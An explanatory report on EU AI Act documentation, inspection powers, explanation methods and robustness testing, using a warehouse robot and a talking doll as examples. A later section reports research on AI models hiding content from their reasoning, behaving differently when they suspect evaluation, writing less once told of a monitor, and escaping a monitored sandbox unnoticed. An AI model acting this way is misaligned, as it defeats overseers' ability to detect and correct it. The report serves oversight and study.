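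The other 60 can still contribute to safety. For example, a maker that has to count its pictures of kneeling people may notice how few it has. Schnitzer and colleagues also found that the risk-related requirements do not explicitly cover distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it meets in use. The general duty to identify foreseeable risks should cover it, but a maker that treats the legal text as a checklist could overlook it.

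### What deployers and the public learn

Deployers, such as the warehouse owner, receive instructions for use but have no right to see the technical file. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists the minimum contents of these instructions. The provider must state the accuracy that deployers can expect, the circumstances that may change it, the risks of foreseeable misuse, the measures for human oversight, the necessary maintenance and any changes planned in advance. Where relevant, the provider must also explain how to collect and read the event logs, which automatically record what the system did. The instructions need not include the signed test reports or the reasons behind the design.

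Good instructions for the robot would turn the file into steps a manager can take. These might include keeping the aisles at 100 lux or brighter, cleaning the lens every week, and stopping the robots before anyone kneels to pick up a label, because the detector misses about one kneeling person in seventeen. A manager who read that figure might well buy a different robot, which is a good reason to require makers to disclose it. For the same reason, a maker might prefer a vague warning such as "performance may vary" to the figure itself.

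High-risk systems must also be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, but it is unclear what this requires of an opaque detector. A provider must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, so a provider whose detector lacks that ability could reasonably leave the entry blank. Article 13 does not expressly require any of the existing methods for explaining single outputs.

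People who only encounter an AI system learn even less. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, providers have had to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with AI, and to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes and emotion recognition. Both provider duties would apply to the doll, since it talks with children and generates speech. The AI Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. A parent can therefore find out that the doll uses AI, but not how often it gives dangerous advice. The parent cannot look this up in the AI Act's public database either, because it covers the sensitive uses in Annex III rather than AI in products such as toys.

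### What an inspector may demand

The file is the maker's own account, so an authority sometimes has to examine the material behind it. The AI Act adds two powers for this purpose, both set out in the European Commission's *Article 74*. The first requires providers of high-risk systems to give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the datasets used for training, validation and testing. Developers use validation data to choose between versions during development and are meant to hold back test data until the end. Access is limited to what is relevant and necessary for the authority's work and can be given remotely, with security safeguards.

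The second power covers source code, the program text that developers write. The authority must give reasons for its request, and it must meet both of these conditions:

1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
2. It has exhausted the tests, audits and other checks that are possible with the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

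Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) observe in their legal commentary, *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, that the AI Act does not explain when access is relevant, necessary or appropriate, and gives no examples. A provider who wants to delay an inspection could contest each of these terms. Authorities may read them generously, but this will not be clear until the first disputes.

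Access to datasets also depends on somebody still having them. Critics of the original proposal warned that the data might no longer exist, and that a duty to keep it could conflict with data protection law, which generally requires companies to hold as little personal data as possible. The robot's training images, for example, show the faces of real workers. The legislators kept the power to access datasets anyway. The AI Act requires providers to keep the technical file for ten years, but sets no such period for the datasets. The doll's maker may also hold only the conversations it used to adapt a language model, while the model's supplier holds the rest of the data.

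The AI Omnibus addressed data deletion for the systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can order a company to retain data and explain its system, and it can impose daily penalties if the company refuses to answer a formal demand for information. But it does not supervise AI in products such as toys and medical devices, and the AI Omnibus did not give national authorities the same express power to order retention.

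Even the two powers in Article 74 may not apply to the robot, because the Commission is not required to carry that article over into machinery law. An inspector would then depend on general market surveillance law, which allows her to demand documents and technical data, examine embedded software as far as necessary, arrive unannounced, and buy a robot under a cover identity and take it apart. The Machinery Regulation also lets authorities request the source code or programming logic of safety software. She can probably obtain most of what she needs under these two laws, but neither gives her an express right to the training images.

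### What she can learn from each kind of access

Source code is the most useful thing an inspector of conventional software can request, because it contains the rules the machine follows. The detector's code, however, contains no rules about people. One part of the code carried out the training, which set millions of numbers called weights. Another part loads these weights, combines them with the camera picture in a fixed sequence of calculations and returns a score. Retraining changes the weights, and therefore the robot's behaviour, but may leave the code unchanged.

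The code is still worth reading for ordinary mistakes. An inspector might find that the program cuts off the bottom of each picture, where a kneeling worker would appear, or that the robot keeps driving when the camera fails. But the code will not help her understand why the detector gave a kneeling worker a score of 0.31. The law places its strictest conditions on the code, although it reveals less than any other item about the learned part of the system.

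Article 74 of the AI Act does not mention weights, and it is debatable whether they count as source code. But another part of the Act explicitly lets a notified body examine the trained model and its parameters once other reasonable means of checking have failed.

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different degrees of access. An inspector who can only query the system can submit pictures and record the scores. She can use these to check the error rates reported in the file, but she finds only the failures she thinks to look for.

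The weights make the search far more efficient. To learn how each pixel of a 100 by 100 picture affects the score using queries alone, she could submit the original and then change one pixel at a time, which takes 10,001 queries. With the weights, she can use a standard calculation to find the gradient, which is the effect of a tiny change in each pixel, with about as much computation as a few queries. She can then alter the picture step by step to lower the score until the detector misses the person. She can also inspect the internal states, the intermediate values between picture and score, to see whether some of them respond to reflective vests rather than to bodies. Altering the picture with the gradient often produces strange pixel patterns that no warehouse camera would record, so she should confirm any weakness with real scenes.

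Training records help her decide what to test. In the table, only 90 of the 1,100 kneeling people lack a vest, which suggests that the detector may have learned to recognise vests. She can test this with a few dozen pictures of people kneeling in dark coats. Without the records, she might have run thousands of queries and never tried a dark coat. Internal test reports can be just as valuable, since the developers may already have found the problem. However, records cannot establish how the detector behaves, because a model may perform well on scenes that were rare in its training data.

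Casper and colleagues conclude that rigorous audits need all of this. They draw on earlier technical research rather than a comparison of real inspections, so it is uncertain how many additional dangerous products an authority would catch if it had the weights. For a small authority with few specialists, combining training records with queries may well be the best use of its staff's time. Where Article 74 applies, it already gives the authority access to the records, and the authority can run the queries on a robot it has bought.

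### Trade secrets and security

Makers object that the records most useful for inspection are also the most commercially valuable. The lawyer Maienza points out in *Trade secrets in the AI era* that an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how its developers trained it rather than in its code. If so, the datasets that authorities can obtain fairly easily may matter more to a company than the code that the law carefully protects. According to Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, large technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, raised concerns about trade secrets during negotiations on the AI Act.

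Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities, notified bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. There are exceptions, such as for people who reveal illegal conduct in the public interest. The duty should deter an official from passing training images to a competitor, but it does not prevent burglary or hacking.

Security is therefore the stronger objection to handing over copies. Someone who stole the detector's weights could use the gradient to design a jacket that stops the robot from detecting its wearer, or could sell the model. An inspector can avoid much of this risk by working at the maker's premises, or over a connection that lets her run calculations without copying the files. Casper and colleagues recommend safeguards of this kind. But the maker then runs the computer and may be able to see which weaknesses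 she is investigating. She also needs to check that the model on it is the one in the robots on sale, which she can do by comparing its scores with those of a robot bought anonymously.

Another reply is to give different audiences different amounts of detail. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes this approach in the rules for general-purpose models, where sensitive information goes to a narrower audience under confidentiality and the public gets a summary of the training content. The rules for high-risk systems similarly divide information between the technical file and the instructions for deployers.

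Such tiers work only if companies do not call everything a secret. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can undermine the transparency duties by claiming that basic system functions are proprietary. The case for keeping the robot's miss rate for kneeling workers secret, for example, is weak, because a warehouse owner needs it to protect people and a competitor could not build a detector from it. There is a stronger case for protecting the exact mixture of training images, which an authority can examine confidentially.

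Confidentiality has a drawback even when the claim to it is genuine. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou report criticism from Busuioc and colleagues, who feared that confidentiality would keep information about AI systems from the public and so prevent civil society from acting on it. Authorities check few products, so it would help if researchers and trade unions could check others.

### How much makers of medical devices disclose

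When rules leave much of the detail to manufacturers, public documentation can omit basic information, as it does for many AI medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, releases public summaries of the evidence for them. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale et al., 2024) examined the summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Fewer than half contained detailed results of performance studies. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 81.6% did not report their age. A hospital that mostly treats elderly patients could not tell from a summary without ages whether the device had been tested on similar patients.

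*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 points, including the source of the data, its size and the model's accuracy. The average score was 3.3 out of 17, and more than half of the summaries reported no measure of performance. Scores rose by less than one point after the FDA and its partners issued guidance on good practice in 2021, which suggests that voluntary guidance has a limited effect.

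There is less evidence from Europe, partly because EU law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most diagnostic software. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) assessed the public documentation of 14 CE-marked AI products for radiology. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% of the possible points for transparency, with a median of 29.1%, though these figures are rough because the sample was small. Information about training data and the limits of safe use was often missing.

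All three studies looked at public documents. The makers may have given regulators and notified bodies far more in confidence, so a test missing from a public summary may still have been run. A hospital would have to ask the maker for the results. From August 2028, the AI Act will entitle EU hospitals to the accuracy figures and known limits of new or significantly changed high-risk devices, but patients and independent researchers will still depend largely on what makers choose to publish.

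## Choosing an explanation method and checking it

A warehouse owner may know that the detector misses about one kneeling person in seventeen without knowing why, and so can't tell whether new training pictures or brighter lamps would fix it. The AI Act lets the maker choose how to respond. The maker can avoid the problem by building a model simple enough to understand, keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation (an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards), or rely on evidence that the system works without explaining its outputs.

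### Using a model people can read

The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the case for readable models. Her main example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these rules applies:

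1. The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
2. The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. The person has more than three prior offences.

COMPAS and the three rules had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. A defendant can check the three rules by hand and point out that the court has his age wrong. Mistakes are harder to find in COMPAS, which also has more entries to get wrong. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

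The three rules look like something a judge might have made up, but an algorithm found them in the data. It searched for the list of rules with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that reduces the share of errors by at least one percentage point. Searches of this kind can take impossibly long, but this one took less than a minute.

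Rudin argues that a readable model doesn't have to be less accurate, contrary to common belief. When the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age, she says, simple and complex models often do about equally well. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from being able to read its models, because this exposed mistakes in the data that it could then correct.

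The grid project is better evidence for Rudin's view than COMPAS is. As she acknowledges, COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, and people could probably understand it if its owner published it. The comparison is a good reason for courts to reject a secret formula, but it is little help in deciding whether to replace a model that is too complex to follow.

The robot's detector is such a model, and its inputs are pixels. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and nobody has found a short list of rules that recognises a kneeling person from pixels. Rudin accepts that complex models brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks designers can make vision models partly readable without losing accuracy. One approach is case-based reasoning, in which the model compares a new picture with stored examples. An inspector might then discover that the detector had matched a worker's bent back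 to a stored picture of a sack of flour. The inspector still could not see why the model rated the two as similar, because the measure of similarity is itself learned.

The readable alternative for the robot may be the conventional laser scanner, with a rule such as "stop if anything is within two metres". This rule protects a kneeling worker as well as a standing one, but it also makes the robot stop for every misplaced pallet. The owner would give up speed for a rule people can read, and Rudin's argument about accuracy isn't enough to decide whether that is worthwhile.

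She suggested two possible laws. The stricter one would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The AI Act contains neither, but the milder rule would fit into it easily, since makers must already explain their main design choices in the technical file. Under the milder rule, the robot's maker would have to report how many kneeling people the scanner missed in the same test runs, and how often it stopped for a pallet. An authority could then judge whether the camera was worth its risks.

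### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

Makers who keep the opaque model can choose from many explanation methods. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes several. A saliency map colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's output varies with one feature across a whole dataset. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, and the robot's maker might find that the detector would have recognised the worker if she had put down her box.

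Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong for some inputs. If an explanation always agreed with the model, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

Even an explanation that predicts every output correctly may give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model built to explain the first could reproduce most of its predictions from race alone. This would imply that defendants got high scores because they were black, although the first model never used race. Saliency maps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image a model used, but not how it used them. Rudin gives the example of a dog picture whose map of evidence for "Siberian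 husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute".

Her first objection is weaker than it seems. An explanation can be useful without replacing the model, just as an engineer can use a braking-distance formula that ignores air resistance to decide how far away to put a light curtain. Hatherley and his co-authors make a similar point about the idealised models that scientists use. They add that we rely on human experts even though the reasons experts give often don't match how they reached a judgement. But the engineer knows roughly how large the formula's error is, while someone looking at a saliency map usually doesn't know how large its error is. This defence of explanations therefore works only if somebody has measured how far the explanation departs from the model.

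An accurate explanation of an output also doesn't justify it. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, argues that interest in explaining outputs has led researchers to neglect whether anyone should accept them. A maker may be able to show that the detector scored a scene at 0.31 because of the box in the worker's arms, but the robot should still have stopped.

Ferrario and Hatherley cite work showing that counterfactual explanations can become invalid when the model changes. If the maker told the warehouse in March that boxes were the problem, and workers have put down their boxes ever since, the April update may have made that advice useless without anyone noticing.

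### Relying on results, as medicine does

One argument for opaque software is that medicine already accepts well-tested treatments that nobody can explain, so it should accept well-tested software on the same terms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. They had good evidence that both drugs helped. Treatments based on plausible theories without such evidence have done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, believing this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. On this view, insisting on a readable but less accurate model would mean missing diseases that the opaque one would have found.

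Under this argument, makers would have to show that the system works for one specific task, compare it with the existing alternative under real conditions, and keep checking it after sale. A hospital could use it only for that task, much as a drug's approval covers only certain illnesses.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health care, also doubts that explanations of single outputs help clinicians much. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which covers one of her talks, reports that she still wants people to use explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

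Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide who could safely go home would therefore have put patients with asthma in great danger. Caruana's group concluded that they needed a readable model, in which they could see and correct the rule about asthma. Defenders of testing reply that the model correctly predicted who dies under normal care, and that nobody should have used it for another purpose without a new test. Both arguments are right, but somebody has to notice that the purpose has changed, which is much easier if they can read the rule.

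The comparison with drugs also has an important limit, because a trial of a drug stays informative for longer than a test of the robot's detector. Lithium is the same substance in every pharmacy and every year, whereas the maker retrains the detector every three months, and each new version is in effect a new drug. The warehouse may change as well, with new shelving or darker uniforms.

It also matters whether a person can judge the output before it causes harm. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025, found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Wood and Rebera similarly argue that people can use opaque systems responsibly without technical explanations if they have good judgement and the minimum necessary knowledge of how the system works. A warehouse manager can use such judgement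 when she decides which aisles the robots may enter, but nobody has time to use it in the half second before a robot hits someone. The case for relying on results alone is therefore weaker for the robot than for software that advises a radiologist.

### Two robots with the same explanation

SHAP, one of the best-known explanation methods, divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. It is based on the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work in the 1950s on how to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. Although the method is precise, its results can obscure the fact that matters most for safety.

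Suppose two robots each have a camera and a heat sensor. The first stops only when both sensors fire. The second stops when either fires. The table gives the output in each situation, with 1 for "person detected" and 0 for "no person".

| Sensors that fire | Robot that needs both | Robot that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Camera only | 0 | 1 |
| Heat sensor only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

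A worker steps into the aisle, both sensors fire, and both robots stop. To explain this, the Shapley method starts from a baseline, here the situation in which neither sensor fires. It then switches the sensors on one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. Because the result can depend on the order, it averages over all possible orders. For the camera, the calculation is

½ × (output with camera only − output with neither) + ½ × (output with both − output with heat sensor only).

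For the robot that needs both sensors, this is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5. For the robot that needs either, it is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5. The heat sensor also gets 0.5 in each robot, because the two sensors play identical roles. Someone who reads only the explanations would think the robots work the same way.

If dust covers the camera and it stops detecting people, the first robot can no longer detect anybody, while the second still can with its heat sensor. Even when both sensors are working, if each misses 5% of people and the misses are independent, the first robot misses 9.75% of people and the second misses 0.25%. The owner may still prefer the first robot because it ignores a false alarm from a single sensor and so stops unnecessarily less often.

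The Shapley method correctly divided the credit for one successful detection, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens when a part fails. She can find out by covering the camera and moving a mannequin into the aisle. She could also request an explanation of a scene in which only the camera fires. The camera would get 0 in the first robot and 1 in the second, which would tell the two robots apart. An explanation of a single output is therefore poor evidence, especially if the maker chose the scene.

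The same thing can happen inside one detector. Suppose an explanation attributes half of a detection to the worker's reflective vest and half to the shape of her body. The detector may need both clues, in which case it will miss every visitor without a vest, or either clue may be enough. The maker has to test the detector on photographs of the same people without vests to find out.

The number of combinations doubles with every input, so 20 inputs give more than a million, and a picture has thousands of pixels. Software therefore groups the pixels into patches and samples some of the combinations. To "switch off" a patch, it has to replace the patch with something else, such as a grey square. A worker with a grey square over her chest is unlike anything in the training pictures, so the detector's response to her may reveal little about its response to real people.

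### Checking whether an explanation is true and useful

Before trusting an explanation method, an assessor can test it, for example by applying it to an untrained model. Hatherley and colleagues recount that Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 and found that explanation methods could still produce reassuring explanations. If a method's explanations look just as sensible for an untrained model, they cannot reveal much about what a trained model has learned.

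Another test is to plant a fault. The robot's maker could train a copy of its detector on pictures in which every person wears a vest, so that it certainly relies on vests, and then check whether the explanation method reveals this. If it doesn't, the method's failure to find a fault in the real detector is weak evidence that it has none. The evidence on whether explanations reveal such faults is mixed. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", printed on pictures from one type of machine, and she believes even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. But Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 that explanations may fail to reveal such false clues. The result probably depends on the kind of clue. A saliency map can easily highlight a word in the corner of a picture, but not a slight blur that covers all of it.

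A method could fail the tests above and still help people. The best evidence that explanations help comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), which reports two experiments with people doing their own jobs. Workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects, and radiologists made 5,650 about whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions. Some saw only the AI's output, while others also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. In the factory, the median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them. Radiologists with heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate, according to Hatherley and colleagues. People with heatmaps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

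Other experiments from the same period had less favourable results. Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Jesus and colleagues (2021) in which explanations sometimes made people and AI perform worse together than they did without them. Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that people reported similar trust in a system whether its explanations were real or contained no information. This should worry regulators, because a maker cannot prove an explanation useful by asking customers whether they like it.

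These findings don't necessarily contradict one another. A factory worker who sees a red patch on a heatmap of a circuit board can look at that spot on the board and decide whether it is cracked. Because she checks the board herself, the heatmap can help her even if it doesn't accurately show how the model reached its answer. When people can't check the answer themselves, an explanation may only make them more confident in it.

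*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a more recent clinical project that fits this reading. A team developed software to predict cerebral palsy from recordings of infants, and the first version gave only a risk score. When it put one infant's risk at 1%, a specialist who had just examined the child was visibly troubled. The developers concluded that she wanted to compare the system's judgement with her own and did not need to know how it worked. In a later case, one clinician saw signs of the condition and two saw none. The system gave a risk of 8% and indicated that the risk was higher in the last 30 seconds, so the specialist and a colleague went straight to that part of the recording and compared what they saw with what the system had detected. This case study of one team does not establish that the diagnoses improved, but it suggests that showing experts where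 to look is a modest and realistic aim for an explanation.

A heatmap on a screen would be worthless to the people in the robot's aisle, who have no time to look at it. The maker's engineers and the inspectors can use it to decide which scenes to test next, as Ghassemi suggests.

The law should therefore be cautious about requiring explanations as such. Replying to critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report that some medical experts oppose including explanation methods in guidelines and standards because they doubt the methods' reliability. If a future European standard does require such methods, it should also require evidence that they find deliberately planted faults. Otherwise makers could comply by supplying a picture that reassures people without informing them.

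### When a language model explains itself

The talking doll appears to need no separate explanation method. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a readable text called a chain of thought. If the doll told a child that a berry was safe to eat, an investigator could look up the steps that led to the answer.

The written reasoning is another output of the model, and the model may have reached its answer in some other way. An assessor can check this by adding a clue that ought not to matter. She might ask the doll's model whether a certain berry is safe, and then ask again after adding that the child's brother thinks it is. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes" but the written reasoning discusses only the berry's colour and shape, it has left out the real cause, which is the brother's opinion. She would need to repeat this with many questions, because models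 can give different answers to the same question by chance.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a large group from several organisations, recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers monitor models' written reasoning for signs of an intention to misbehave. They warned that some misbehaviour would escape notice and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way might not last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models were bad at shaping their written reasoning on request, which made it harder for them to hide anything there.

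By December, however, several of the properties that make advanced AI models possible to monitor were weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The report is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models before release. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

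To measure this, the researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write down any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems of up to about six minutes. The reasoning Astra does write down may still be true. But for a growing range of problems, surely including whether a child may eat a berry, people can no longer assume that a model had to write out its work to reach an answer.

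AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the test measures their ability to conceal content, not how often they do so in ordinary use.

Models may also write differently when they suspect they are being watched. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test before release. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after it told them about a monitor. This is a problem for conformity assessment, because the explanations an assessor reads should resemble the ones the product will produce when a child uses it at home.

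The trend is unlikely to reverse by itself, because it seems to come from the same changes that improve models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, or after some changes to their architecture. Later training by trial and error, and training on text that other models wrote, can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link with text prediction and asked all the leading laboratories to publish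 their figures. The maker of the doll may therefore replace the doll's language model with a newer one that gives fewer dangerous answers but whose written reasoning is less useful to an investigator.

An assessor could ignore the reasoning and watch only what a model does. AISI tried this in a simulation, asking models to break out of a restricted computer environment while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. The researchers had switched off Mythos 5.2's safeguards. In the weakest environment, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Watching actions is therefore still useful, especially when doing harm takes many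 steps, but the doll can do harm with one sentence.

The EU has a relevant rule outside its product law. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models turns this request into a report to the Commission's AI Office. Toy makers do not receive that report, so the doll's maker would have to ask for the same information under its written agreement with the supplier, if it has one. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not accept this in exchange for new capabilities. A toy maker has little influence over developers, but it can choose an older or simpler model, which may well be better for a doll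 that only needs to answer children's questions.

### Looking inside the model

An assessor who has the weights can also study the detector's intermediate values. She takes two steps to find out whether the detector relies on reflective vests.

1. She shows the detector 1,000 pictures of people with reflective vests and 1,000 of people without, and records the intermediate values each time. She then trains a very simple model, called a probe, to tell from those values whether there was a vest. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the detector contains information about vests.
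2. She changes those values so that the probe no longer finds a vest, leaves the picture as it was, and lets the detector finish its calculation. If the score drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the detector was using the information.

The second step is essential because a model can contain information it never uses. It also takes skill, since values that carry information about vests may also carry information about bodies, and the score may have dropped because she damaged both.

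This kind of work can give an assessor good evidence that a particular fault exists and direct her to the pictures that will confirm it. It is much weaker as evidence that a system is safe. She looked for vests because the training records had made her suspicious, and her probe would not have revealed a fault she had not thought of, such as failing to detect people near yellow floor markings. With a language model, there are far more things to look for.

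AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use, and investigations after an incident. Examining a model's internal values could help with all three, but AISI concluded in December 2026 that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. The robot's detector has never produced visible reasoning. Its maker can use a probe to find weaknesses, but will have to run tests to show how often the robot fails to stop.

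## Assessing risk and testing robustness

Before running those tests, the maker has to decide which failures to count and how many to accept. The AI Act leaves most of these decisions to the provider. Its articles on risk management and robustness will apply to the robot only through the Commission's delegated act for machinery, so the example again assumes that the delegated act will keep their wording.

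### From a hazard to a test

Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce each risk through design as far as technically feasible, add safeguards against risks it cannot remove, and inform deployers about the rest. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Schnitzer and colleagues classed all 18 requirements in Article 9 as process duties. None directly addresses a risk specific to AI, so the provider has to find those risks itself.

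The article covers only risks that design or information can reasonably reduce. Few risks should fall outside it, because a warning in the instructions counts as information.

A draft European standard, prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), adds detail to the process. It defines risk by the likelihood and severity of harm. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft doesn't specify acceptable levels. They must also take account of the state of the art, which means generally accepted good practice rather than the latest research. If most warehouse robots had a heat sensor, a maker who left one out would probably have to explain why.

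The most important failure for the robot is a dangerous miss, in which it does not brake in time for someone in its path. The maker should also list other possible failures, such as a load sliding off when the robot brakes hard, or needless stops annoying workers so much that they tape over the camera.

The maker then sets a tolerable rate of dangerous misses. Suppose it accepts one in 10 million encounters, where an encounter is a person in the robot's path. A robot with 1,000 encounters a day would then fail to stop for someone about once in 27 years, but a fleet of 1,000 such robots would do so about once every ten days. A maker that looks only at the single robot could easily accept a rate it would reject for the fleet.

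The detector in the technical file has a miss rate of one in 200, which is 50,000 times the tolerable rate. Retraining might reduce the misses severalfold. Adding a heat sensor that can stop the robot by itself and misses one person in 1,000 would lower the combined rate to one in 200,000 if the two sensors failed independently. That is still 50 times too high, and independence is an optimistic assumption because a stack of boxes can hide a worker from both sensors. The maker would also have to slow the robot near people, fit a bumper that stops it on contact, and tell the owner to keep people from working on the floor while robots are moving.

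Only a test of the complete robot can show whether all this is enough. The maker has to test it in conditions that match customers' warehouses, including dim aisles, cluttered shelves and dirty lenses. Article 9 requires providers to test before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Otherwise, a maker could pick a threshold after seeing that its robot had met it.

### Making "robustness" testable

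*Article 15* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (European Commission) requires AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this resilience. The Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

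Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the wording on robustness is too vague to test. They report that an existing technical document on neural networks describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No test could show that a system meets this description. In their view, a provider must first specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and under which disturbances.

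What to measure depends on which mistakes do the most harm. In a video filter for children, Tamponi and colleagues would rather block some harmless videos than let a harmful one through. For the robot, a missed person is worse than a needless stop, so the maker should measure how the rate of missed people changes under stress. Overall accuracy could stay the same while misses rose and needless stops fell.

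Two studies of similar AI systems that classify medical images tested robustness to different dangers. One team tested a system for kidney cancer against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a system for tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. A hospital could learn little from either result about the other danger.

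Some of the vagueness is unavoidable in a law that covers dolls, robots and diagnostic software. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that standards may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It says they should define the criteria for choosing measures and the conditions for testing. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a general standard can be precise enough to use. They propose adding specific standards for each field and a shared collection of test methods that providers can help update.

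Their proposal seems right for products like the robot, whose makers face similar dangers and could share a test course. Until such standards exist (the general ones are already late), each maker chooses both the test and the pass mark. Two makers could follow the same draft standard while one accepted a hundred times as many misses as the other.

### Faults, unfamiliar scenes and deliberate tricks

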